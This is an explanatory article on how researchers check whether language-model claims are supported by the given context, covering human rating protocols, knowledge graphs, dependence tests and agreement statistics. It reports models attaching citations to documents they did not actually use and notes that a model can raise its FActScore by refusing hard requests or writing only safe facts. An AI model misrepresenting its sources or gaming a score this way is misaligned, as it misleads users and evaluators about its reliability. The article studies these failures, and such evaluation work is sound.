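# Checking whether a language model's claims are supported by its context: human raters, knowledge graphs and comparison with and without the context

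## What does it mean for a claim to be supported by its context?

People often give a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a text to work from, perhaps a news article to summarise or a contract to answer questions about. The reply reads as if it all came from that text, but models misread figures, add details from elsewhere and sometimes invent them. Researchers have developed several ways to check whether the text supports what the model wrote, and these do not all test the same thing.

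The *context* is the text the model receives with the question. Sometimes the user pastes it into the prompt. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search step fetches passages from a document collection or the web, and the model answers from those. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Among the approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve passages before the model writes, and in another 20% the user supplies the evidence in the prompt.

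A model can also make many claims without any context, using what it learned in training. This is called its *parametric knowledge* because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If someone asks for the capital of Germany and attaches a page about Germany, the answer "Berlin" could come from the page or from the model's parametric knowledge.

### Claims and the context

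Evaluators split an answer into *atomic claims* because even a single sentence can be partly right. Each atomic claim is a short statement that asserts one thing and that a reader can judge without the rest of the answer. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, did this with descriptions of city neighbourhoods. Perez gave each model a "spatial brief", a compact set of computed figures about the area within walking distance of a point, and then asked about the place. Perez counts three claims in "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit", and a brief can support the number of residents but contain nothing about transit.

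A claim usually needs some rewriting before it can stand alone. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and when he was that age. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, evaluate the full meaning the sentence has in its conversation, which here is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. By their test, a source P supports a statement s if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The context *supports* a claim, then, when a reader who accepts the context would have to accept the claim.

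A claim can be supported by what the context implies as well as by what it states. The paragraph about Harrison doesn't state his age when the album was released, so the reader has to work it out from his date of birth, in February 1943, and the album's release in November 1968. The reader also needs some background, such as the assumption that "his debut solo album" means Harrison's. Raters disagree about how much background is too much, and *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) uses separate labels for explicit support, implicit support and support that only outside knowledge provides.

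The context *contradicts* a claim when it implies that the claim is false. If it implies neither the claim nor its negation, the claim is *absent* from the context. Both kinds of claim are "unsupported". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates the difference with an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that says the FDA rejected the vaccine contradicts the article. If a summary says China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, that claim is absent from the article, and a reader with only the article cannot tell whether it is true.

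Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) put this in logical notation in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They write R ⊨ c when the reference text R provides sufficient evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when R contradicts c. R ⊭ c means that the evidence for c is insufficient, so a checker who finds only this doesn't yet know whether c is false.

Many papers use the terms *intrinsic* and *extrinsic hallucination* for roughly this pair. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators mark 2,500 pairs of a BBC article and a one-sentence summary. A hallucination counted as intrinsic if the summary misrepresented material from the article, and one of the paper's examples is a description of a politician that the article neither confirms nor contradicts. The 2022 survey narrowed "intrinsic" to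 contradiction. Before comparing percentages of intrinsic errors from different papers, one therefore has to check which definition the annotators used.

### Support, truth and dependence

A claim is *true* when it is correct in the world, whatever the context contains. One summary in the study by Maynez and colleagues correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, though the date doesn't appear in the article. Correct additions like this were rare among the systems they studied: over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Those systems date from 2020, so we can't assume the figure holds for current models.

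A claim can be supported by its context and still be false if the context is wrong. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues built *FaithEval*, a benchmark of about 4,900 problems, some with contexts that contradict common knowledge. An answer that follows such a context is supported but false. According to *HalluLens* (2025), which reviews the benchmark, models often revert to common knowledge in these cases, giving answers that are true but contradicted by the context. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth from their test and leave the quality of the source to a separate check.

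Valjakka and colleagues show what happens when an evaluation runs the two together. They compare two rules for calling an answer a hallucination:

- Under the faithfulness rule, an answer fails if it contains any claim c with R ⊭ c.
- Under the factual rule, it fails only if it contains a claim with R ⊨ ¬c, or a specific, checkable claim that is false.

The faithfulness and factual rules both pass a bare correct answer, and both reject a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail attached. Only the faithfulness rule also rejects a correct answer with a true detail that the short reference lacks. In their tests on 900 question–answer pairs, language models that judged by a faithfulness-style prompt tended to flag answers that the human annotator had accepted. A prompt with the factual criterion improved agreement with the annotator for most combinations of judge and answering model.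 The factual rule can still count a true claim as a hallucination, because it fails any answer that contradicts the reference, even if the reference is mistaken.

*Dependence* is the degree to which an output, or its probability, changes when someone removes or alters the context. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" and cites a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from parametric knowledge and then attached a document that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The output is the same either way, so comparing the answer with the document cannot show which happened. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) makes the same point and looks for the difference inside the model.

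Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens. They replaced a value, typically a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had relied on the passages, while one that repeated the original had relied on its parametric knowledge. Across six models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from parametric knowledge. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation. The rates are rough because they depend on the size of the edit. For one model, the rate rose from 4.6% when the false date was a few years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

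If a model answers correctly when the context lacks the necessary information, that is another sign that it used parametric knowledge, though *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) treats this only as a possible sign.

Support, truth and dependence can each be present or missing, and all eight combinations can occur, as these invented cases illustrate. The values in the last column are assumed, because nobody can determine them from the output.

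| Context | Output | Supported? | True? | Dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council minutes record the approval of a bridge | "The council approved the bridge." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An encyclopedia entry lists Berlin as Germany's capital | "Berlin is the capital of Germany." | Yes | Yes | No |
| The minutes misprint an 8–3 vote as 9–2 | "The vote was 9 to 2." | Yes | No | Yes |
| An article repeats the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon | "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon." | Yes | No | No |
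| A passage covers only Marie Curie's Nobel Prize of 1903 | "She won another in 1911." | No (absent) | Yes | Yes |
| A travel blog covers Berlin's nightlife | "Berlin is the capital of Germany." | No (absent) | Yes | No |
| The minutes record the approval of a bridge and the rejection of a tunnel | "The council rejected the bridge." | No (contradicted) | No | Yes |
| A page on Australian beaches omits the capital | "Sydney is the capital of Australia." | No (absent) | No | No |

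A claim can depend on a passage that does not contain it, as in the Curie row. The passage does not mention her second prize, but the model would not have generated that claim without a passage about her, so removing the passage changes the output.

Writers use "faithful" in more than one of these senses, so "supported" and "dependent" are safer words. *GRACE* (2026) calls a reasoning step faithful if all its claims are supported by the context or follow logically from it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

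Perez's labels record both whether a claim is correct and its source, meaning whether the model could have produced the claim from the brief alone. In a hypothetical answer about central Paris, "over 90 restaurants" misreads a brief that lists 79, while "three metro stations" has no basis in the brief. Both claims are errors, but misreading and invention probably need different fixes, so it helps an evaluator to label them separately. The source label doesn't establish that the model relied on the brief, because a claim that matches the brief could still have come from parametric knowledge, though that is unlikely for a population count computed for one particular 400-metre walk.

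Each of the three main checking methods suits one of the questions. Human raters test support by comparing a claim with the text. Software tests truth by looking the claim up in a knowledge graph, though this works only as far as the graph is correct and complete. A *knowledge graph* is a store of facts in which nodes represent entities, such as people and places, and labelled edges represent the relations between them. Each fact is a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Berlin, capital of, Germany). To test dependence, an evaluator compares the model's behaviour with and without the context. But as Rashkin and colleagues point out, the source itself may be a knowledge graph, in which case looking the claim up in that graph tests support.

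### Kappa, alpha and AUC

Studies of these methods measure how well raters agree and how well a detector separates supported claims from unsupported ones.

Raw agreement flatters raters when one label dominates. Two people who call nearly everything supported will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

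Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 claims supported, and they agree on 90 claims. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "supported" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both say "unsupported" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. It is this low despite 90% agreement because the raters agree on only five of the ten claims that each flagged as unsupported. If each rater had called 50 claims supported and they still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

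A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and negative values mean less than chance. When one label is much more common than the others, kappa can be very low even if raters mostly agree. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the trial randomised individuals or communities. Agreement was 84% but kappa was 0.04; one evaluator had put all 57 trials in the same category. Because of this sensitivity, *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) warns against fixed cut-offs for "good" agreement, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) advises against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms. Most claims in a good summary are supported,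 so a low kappa for a summary's claims doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless. Kappa is best read alongside the raw agreement and the share of each label.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is calculated from disagreement rather than agreement. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For the two raters above, it is about 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it can handle any number of raters and missing ratings. When Zapf and colleagues randomly deleted half the ratings in simulated data, alpha stayed accurate, while a related measure of kappa for multiple raters was off by more than 20%. With complete labels, the choice between alpha and kappa matters little. Perez compared a human annotator with a language model on 2,203 claims and reports 85% agreement, a kappa of 0.685 and an alpha of 0.684. That kappa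 is higher than the one in the worked example, even though the raw agreement is lower, because Perez's labels were spread more evenly and chance agreement was only about 0.52.

*AUC* (area under the curve, also written AUROC) applies to detectors that give each claim a suspicion score. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random unsupported claim as more suspect than a random supported one. Take five sentences:

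| Suspicion score | Human verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Unsupported |
| 0.7 | Supported |
| 0.6 | Unsupported |
| 0.4 | Supported |
| 0.2 | Supported |

Two unsupported and three supported sentences make six pairs. The detector orders five of them correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In the sixth pair, it ranks the supported sentence, at 0.7, above the unsupported one, at 0.6. A tie counts as half a pair. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and one that orders every pair correctly scores 1.

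Researchers also use this measure for other pairs of classes. Abbas and colleagues used it to test how well various scores distinguish between claims that came from parametric knowledge and claims that came from the passages. Scores from an *entailment model*, a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another, averaged 0.51. The best comparisons of the model's predictions with and without the context averaged 0.79.

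AUC doesn't account for how rare unsupported claims are, which determines whether a detector is useful in practice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a detector catches 40 of them while wrongly flagging a tenth of the other 950. Only 40 of its 135 flags are correct. Abbas and colleagues found that, at the rates they had measured, at most 45% of their own detector's flags were correct.

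## How do people judge whether a claim is supported?

In a rating study, people compare a model's answer with the text that should support it and record whether it does. Without instructions, raters apply different standards, so researchers specify how to divide the answer, where to look for evidence and which labels to use. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) includes the full instructions for its annotators, who labelled 560 claims from a model's answers to 20 questions about the news.

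### From an answer to a verdict

Someone first has to split the answer into claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Metropolitansky and Larson used a language-model tool, Claimify, to extract the claims and then removed redundant ones by hand, which left an average of 28 per answer.

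Even an extracted claim may have several parts. One example in the instructions is the claim that India overtook China as the most populous country as of 2021. For this to be true, India must have become the most populous country, it must have done so by 2021, and China must have held the position before. Annotators had to ask what must be true for the whole claim to be true, then look for evidence on each part.

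Rewriting a claim so that it stands alone may require words from elsewhere in the answer. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, give the example of a summary of US Supreme Court confirmation hearings, where one sentence says that the key issues included "his views on presidential power". The rewritten claim replaces "his" with "Brett Kavanaugh's", a name taken from another sentence of the summary. If a rewrite names the wrong person, the rater judges a claim that the model never made.

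Raters then have to find the evidence. Annotators for Metropolitansky and Larson skimmed the articles, searched for key terms and pasted at least one quotation into a spreadsheet when they judged a claim supported or refuted. A second person can check a quotation quickly. If a claim doesn't appear in the text, the rater has nothing to quote and must search the whole text to confirm that it is missing. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI, an assistant with web search, and seven could be identified as unsupported only by reading an entire Wikipedia page. One of the seven listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye, whose page doesn't mention it.

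How much the rater must read also depends on how precisely the model cites. Of the papers surveyed by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% work with citations to whole documents, 40% to paragraphs and only 12% to single sentences.

The rater then chooses a label. Metropolitansky and Larson offered five and later merged them into three verdicts:

| Label | When it applies | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
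| All parts are supported | The articles state or strongly imply every part | Fully supported |
| At least one part is refuted | The articles contradict a part or strongly imply that it is false | Not fully supported |
| Conflicting evidence with no clear resolution | The evidence on a part points both ways | Inconclusive |
| Insufficient evidence | None of the labels above fits, and at least one part lacks support | Not fully supported |
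| I don't understand the claim | The claim is unclear for any reason | Excluded |

If the articles refute one part of a claim and conflict on another, annotators choose "refuted". They can use publication dates to resolve a conflict, but not their own opinion of which newspaper is more trustworthy. They also can't use outside knowledge, so even a claim everyone knows to be true gets "insufficient evidence" if the articles never mention it.

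Annotators also ticked a box whenever they felt unsure, and the researchers promised not to penalise them for it. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.68 on the 56% of claims where nobody ticked the box, 0.38 on the rest, and 0.49 overall. Ticked boxes therefore identify many of the claims on which raters will disagree, and the box is very easy to add.

Finally, each claim needs a single verdict. For 81% of the claims, this was the majority label. One of the two researchers, who had labelled every claim as a fifth annotator, decided the rest. In these cases, there was no majority, the other annotators had missed evidence or misapplied the instructions, or the claim rested on articles they had not seen.

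That last problem arises whenever an answer draws on a large collection. The answers came from GraphRAG, in which a language model extracts entities and relations from every document, summarises them in several rounds and writes its answer from the summaries. A claim could rest on any of 1,479 articles. Four freelancers could not practically search them all for every claim, so Metropolitansky and Larson chose questions that each concerned a single news story and gave the freelancers only the nine or ten articles linked to it. The fifth annotator, a researcher, had access to the whole collection.

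The ten articles were enough to judge 87% of the claims. For the other 13%, a freelancer's verdict of "insufficient evidence" might just mean that the evidence was not in those articles, so the researcher's label was final. Those verdicts are less reliable because no second person judged the claims with the full evidence. As a check, the researchers found 79 claims that followed from material the original dataset's annotators had already accepted, and they had labelled 78 of them fully supported. The check did not cover the claims they had labelled as unsupported.

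### Attributable to Identified Sources

Rashkin and colleagues built their protocol, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), around the "According to P, s" test. It has two yes/no questions, and the interface hides the source during the first:

1. The rater sees the output and any earlier turns of the conversation, and judges whether all of its information is understandable. An unclear pronoun or garbled grammar is a reason to answer no, and the rating then ends.
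2. If the answer is yes, the source appears, and the rater judges whether it supports all the information in the output. One altered detail, misleading wording or a missing piece of context is enough for a no.

Raters don't see the source at first, because readers who know it may overlook unclear wording in the output. For example, someone who has just read an article about George Harrison knows who "he" is and may not notice that the output never makes it clear. Raters can also flag items that are impossible to judge, such as those with corrupted text.

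The published support score covers only the outputs that passed the first question, so it should be read alongside the share that passed. In a test on conversational question answering, a small version of the language model T5 produced understandable answers 43% of the time, and the source supported 83% of those, so about 36% of all its answers passed both questions. After the model was trained on the task, the figures were 99% and 88%, so about 87% passed both. The two versions would look almost equally good if judged by their support scores alone.

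Nine full-time annotators rated the outputs, with five rating each one, and the majority verdict counted. The annotators began with 50 to 100 practice items on which they had to justify every verdict in writing, and the researchers used these justifications to find and correct misunderstandings. Across the four datasets, pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 92% of the support verdicts, with an alpha between 0.69 and 0.79. By the end, annotators took an average of 73 seconds to rate a conversational answer and 264 seconds to rate a news summary, largely because a summary requires them to read a whole article.

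A high AIS score doesn't make a summary good. MatchSum, a system that only copies sentences from the article, scored 99%. Human-written highlights that news sites published with similar articles scored only 54%, though the unsupported ones aren't necessarily false.

### FActScore

Under AIS, an output fails if any part of it lacks support. Min and colleagues wanted a score that distinguishes an answer with one unsupported claim from an answer with twenty. They had three systems write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. The language model InstructGPT drafted a list of the atomic claims in each biography, and one group of annotators corrected it. A second group used English Wikipedia to label each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request.

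For an answer y with the set of atomic claims A, and a reference source C, the score is

f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / |A|

where |A| is the number of claims. The FActScore of a model is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The formula rests on three assumptions: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether C supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that C doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia fit these fairly well. Even so, the second assumption gives a wrong birthplace the same weight as a wrong minor award. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, starts from the same three assumptions.

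InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote the biographies from parametric knowledge, without being given the Wikipedia pages, so the 2023 scores measure how well the claims agree with a trusted reference rather than whether a context supports them. The formula works equally well when C is the context.

The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. These systems are long out of date, but ChatGPT's results show how the formula treats irrelevant claims and refusals. The published breakdown is 50.0% supported, 27.5% unsupported, 8.3% irrelevant and 14.2% refusals to answer. Dividing 50.0 by the sum of the first three, 85.8, gives the reported 58.3%. Irrelevant claims therefore lower the score even when they are true, while refusals don't count. A model can raise its score by refusing difficult requests, or by writing a short answer that contains only safe facts. The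 score also depends on which people the model is asked about. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for well-known people to 16% for obscure ones.

Labelling cost about $4 per biography. Only a tenth of the data had labels from two freelancers, who agreed on 88% to 96% of them.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures that raters can use to check an answer with citations. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A system that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

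Statements here are whole sentences, and every sentence about the outside world needs a citation, even an obvious one like "The Pope is Catholic". For each citation, the rater decides whether the page supports all, some or none of the sentence. A page that supports all of it always counts towards precision. A page that supports only part counts if the cited pages together support the whole sentence and no single page does. Without that exception, a system would lose points for combining evidence from two pages.

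Take an invented answer about a library, with five citations, A to E:

| Sentence | What the cited pages support | Sentence fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1962 and holds 40,000 books. | A: the year; B: the number of books | Yes | A and B |
| It closed for repairs in 2019. | C: everything; D: the closure but not the year | Yes | C |
| It reopened in 2021 with a café. | E: the reopening but not the café | No | None |
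| Entry is free. | No citation | No | None |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. D doesn't count because C is enough on its own. Liu and colleagues also combine the two measures in a harmonic mean, F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 55% here.

They applied these measures to four search assistants in early 2023, using 1,450 queries and 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%, but recall ranged from 11% for YouChat to 69% for perplexity.ai. These percentages are now of historical interest, but the definitions apply to any system that cites its sources.

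*CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that an answer rely on the correct source when several disagree. Recall and precision don't cover this, because a citation to an outdated page that fully supports an outdated price would count towards both.

### Ratings of newer assistants

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news, published with the BBC as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added editorial comment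 and context. For each criterion they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know".

They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most frequent problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy. Gemini raised the average considerably:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
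|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The sourcing figure counts whole answers, so it doesn't give the share of claims that were unsupported. An answer could fail because a cited page didn't support a claim, because the assistant gave no source, or because nobody could verify what it said about its sources. In one answer, Gemini attributed statements to a Radio France programme but linked to a video from the British newspaper the *Telegraph* that contained none of the information. The programme was also satire, which Gemini presented as fact. A rater who checked only whether the programme contained those words could have missed that it was satire.

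The BBC had published a smaller study with a similar method in February 2025. In the BBC's own sample, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the second round. The comparison is rough because the second round switched to the assistants' free consumer versions. The second-round answers date from May and June 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the products people use in late 2026.

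Medical answers need raters with medical training, whose time is expensive. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore used doctors mainly to test an automatic rater. Their system, SourceCheckup, used GPT-4 to judge whether the sources cited by five language models supported the models' statements. It examined more than 40,000 pairs of a statement and a source, drawn from answers to 1,200 medical questions. GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

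Eswaran and colleagues summarise the result as 50% to 90% of citations lacking full support, and attribute the verdicts to human annotators. But Wu and colleagues describe an automated evaluation, with the doctors as a check on it. The range would also mean something quite different if it referred to whole responses rather than citations, because a response with twenty statements fails if even one lacks support.

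### Choosing a design

The rating studies differ in what the rater judges, how many labels there are and who does the rating:

| Study | Unit | Labels for support | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | Whole output | Yes or no | Trained full-time annotators, five per output |
| Min and colleagues | Atomic claim | Supported, not supported, irrelevant | Freelancers, usually one per claim |
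| Liu and colleagues | Sentence and citation | Yes or no for sentences; full, partial or none for citations | Crowd workers, usually one per answer |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | Extracted claim | Five | Four freelancers and one researcher |
| EBU and BBC | Whole answer | No, some or significant issues; don't know | Journalists |

Whether raters judge single claims or whole answers can change the result more than the choice of model does. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 atomic claims each. If 95% of a model's claims are supported, and errors are independent, only about 17% (0.95³⁵) of such answers will be free of errors. The same model could then be reported as "95% of claims are supported" or "83% of answers contain an unsupported claim". Single claims are better for locating errors and for comparing models that make many errors. But Rashkin and colleagues rated whole summaries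 because two statements can each be supported and still mislead together, for instance when the summary puts events in the wrong order.

Using more than two labels lets raters distinguish claims that the context contradicts from claims it doesn't mention. An evaluator who collects only yes/no verdicts and may need that distinction later would have to have the claims rated again. A "partially supported" label is less useful. Min and colleagues argue that its meaning is subjective and that it can lower agreement between raters, and they avoid it by splitting sentences further. The best compromise seems to be Metropolitansky and Larson's approach, which is to collect detailed labels and merge them for the analysis, provided the instructions specify which label takes priority when a claim fits more than one.

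Two of the researchers behind AIS labelled 50 summaries and 50 conversational answers themselves, discussed their verdicts, and compared them with those of the trained annotators. The two groups agreed less about support (alpha was 0.61 for summaries and 0.54 for conversational answers) than the annotators did with one another, and the researchers were generally stricter. The groups agreed far less about whether a summary was understandable, with an alpha of −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

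These "experts" were careful readers rather than specialists in the subject. Specialists can understand a medical source that a crowd worker couldn't, but they are also more likely to accept an unsupported claim because they know it is true. Researchers who use specialists should ask them about truth and support separately, as the EBU and BBC did with accuracy and sourcing.

In all these studies, raters judge each output on its own. They could instead compare two outputs and choose the one that the context supports better. They then wouldn't have to decide how much support is enough, and the method may suit a developer who only needs to choose between two versions of a model. But it produces a ranking, not an error rate, so an answer with ten unsupported claims would rank above one with twelve, even though neither is reliable.

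Raters comparing answers side by side also need to be asked specifically about support, because an answer can seem useful without being supported. In the study by Liu and colleagues, raters scored how useful each answer seemed before they checked its citations. They gave YouChat the highest average score, 4.62 out of 5, but its citations fully supported only 11% of its statements.

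## How far can human verdicts be trusted?

When two raters disagree about whether a text supports a claim, one of them may have made a mistake, such as missing a sentence or misapplying the instructions. The claim or the text may also have more than one reasonable reading. Raters who read both the same way can still differ on how much a reader may add from general knowledge. Checking the work corrects mistakes, but the other two kinds of disagreement persist however careful the raters are, unless the instructions settle them.

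### Mistakes, ambiguity and background knowledge

For *AMBIFC*, Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024) turned search queries into about 10,700 claims. Crowd workers then labelled passages from Wikipedia as supporting, refuting or neutral towards the claims. Their agreement was modest, with an alpha of 0.49.

Mistakes seem to explain only a small part of this. The researchers reviewed over 12,500 of the workers' tasks and sent corrections for 400 of them, or 3.2%. They corrected only departures from the instructions, not differences of opinion. They checked error-prone workers more often, so the rate across all tasks may have been lower.

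Ambiguity was more common. One claim was "You cannot have a skunk as a pet", and the passage said that keeping skunks is legal in Britain. Five workers chose "refutes", one "supports" and one "neutral". The claim doesn't name a country, so each answer is defensible. To see how much ambiguous features like this matter, the researchers marked them in 384 claims. Together with factors such as length and negation, these features accounted for about 37% of the variation in agreement. Vague words and missing conditions were most strongly linked to disagreement.

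Workers often flagged doubt about the passages they disagreed on. Among passages with at least five labels, alpha was 0.55 where nobody had flagged doubt and 0.21 where somebody had. Metropolitansky and Larson found a similar pattern with their "unsure" box. Workers who reached different verdicts also tended to rely on different sentences. In heavily contested passages, alpha for the choice of evidence sentences was 0.26 among all workers but 0.57 among those who gave the same verdict. It therefore helps to have raters record their evidence. If one rater quotes a sentence that another overlooked, the second may change their verdict. If both quote the same sentence and still disagree, the cause is more likely to be the wording or background knowledge.

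*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* gives an example of the background-knowledge problem. A news article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says he won the Masters Tournament. Golf fans know that the winner receives a green jacket, so they may consider the claim supported. Other readers would find no mention of the tournament in the article's sentence.

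### Sentences that need outside knowledge

The paper's label for such sentences is "Out-Dependent". A sentence s gets this label when the document D alone doesn't imply it, but D and outside knowledge E together do (D ⊭ s but E ∪ D ⊨ s). Knowledge of the language doesn't count as outside knowledge. Raters had to cite a reliable web page that supplied the missing information, which makes it harder to choose the label just because a case is difficult.

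A separate label, "Ambiguous", covers sentences whose verdict depends on how they are read. For example, one summary says that a factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if "in 2007" refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the move.

Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models. They judged 74% faithful, 15% unfaithful, 9% Out-Dependent and under 1% ambiguous. The rest stated no facts. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and another 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous. If the instructions were to count that 16% as errors too, the same labels would give GPT-5 an error rate of 22% instead of 6%.

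The choice can affect the scores of automatic detectors just as much, though the paper doesn't measure this directly. Its headline accuracy scores leave out the ambiguous sentences and the Out-Dependent ones, which detectors mostly called faithful. GPT-5, used as a detector, caught 71% of about 300 unfaithful sentences. If the roughly 180 Out-Dependent sentences counted as unsupported and GPT-5 accepted every one, the share it caught would fall to about 44%, a calculated lower bound. Accepting those sentences would be correct under a policy that permits outside knowledge.

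A second score in the paper does include these sentences. This score, a loss, is the share of pairs that a detector ranks in the wrong order, with ties again counting as half. It is like AUC in reverse, but with several degrees of faithfulness instead of two classes. The best detector, GPT-5 with access to the web pages the raters had saved, had a loss of 31.9%. This loss can't be attributed to outside knowledge alone, because a detector that only answers "faithful" or "unfaithful" has to tie some pairs, such as a sentence the document states and one it merely implies.

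### One label for a whole summary

Benchmarks often give each summary a single label, and the usual rule is that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels follow this rule or whether raters accept a summary when most of it is right.

The benchmarks had no human labels for individual sentences, so the researchers had five language models label each sentence 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful). They then combined the sentence labels by taking either the minimum, which is 0 if any sentence is labelled 0, as the strict rule requires, or the mean, which gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one error has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. The researchers calculated how strongly each score correlated with the human labels.

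If the models made no mistakes and the raters were strict, the minimum would match the human labels exactly and have a correlation of 1. The mean would do worse. For summaries of M sentences, each faithful with probability p independently of the others, its squared correlation would be

ρ² = M pᴹ⁻¹ / (1 + p + … + pᴹ⁻¹)

With three sentences and p = 0.8, ρ is about 0.89. Real models make mistakes, and these affect the minimum more than the mean, because one wrong 0 can change the minimum from 1 to 0. The researchers therefore calculated how often a model could misjudge sentences before strict raters might produce a higher correlation for the mean. The limit was 17.5% on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On DiverSumm and HaluEval, any error rate below 50% was acceptable. If a model stays below the limit and the mean correlates at least as well as the minimum, the labels don't follow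 the strict rule.

As a second test, a reviewer checked sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries with a human label of "faithful":

| Benchmark | Models for which the mean correlated better | "Faithful" summaries with a sentence all five rejected | Rejected sentences the reviewer confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
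| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. HaluEval counts existing news summaries as faithful and those ChatGPT was asked to make unfaithful as unfaithful, so its labels don't come from raters. On AggreFact-Other, only 28 sentences were usable for estimating the models' error rates, and the 95% intervals for three of the five models extend past the limit. On AggreFact-CNN all five intervals do, although the paper's main text says that every interval stays below the limit. The calculation also assumes that models wrongly accept and wrongly reject sentences equally often, but the prompt told them to reject a sentence when in doubt.

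The test also cannot distinguish a rater who tolerates an error from one who never noticed it. For at least 368 of the 1,017 summaries in AggreFact-CNN, raters were asked to mark individual errors, and the benchmark's creators applied the strict rule afterwards. If one of these summaries is labelled "faithful" but contains an error, the raters probably missed it.

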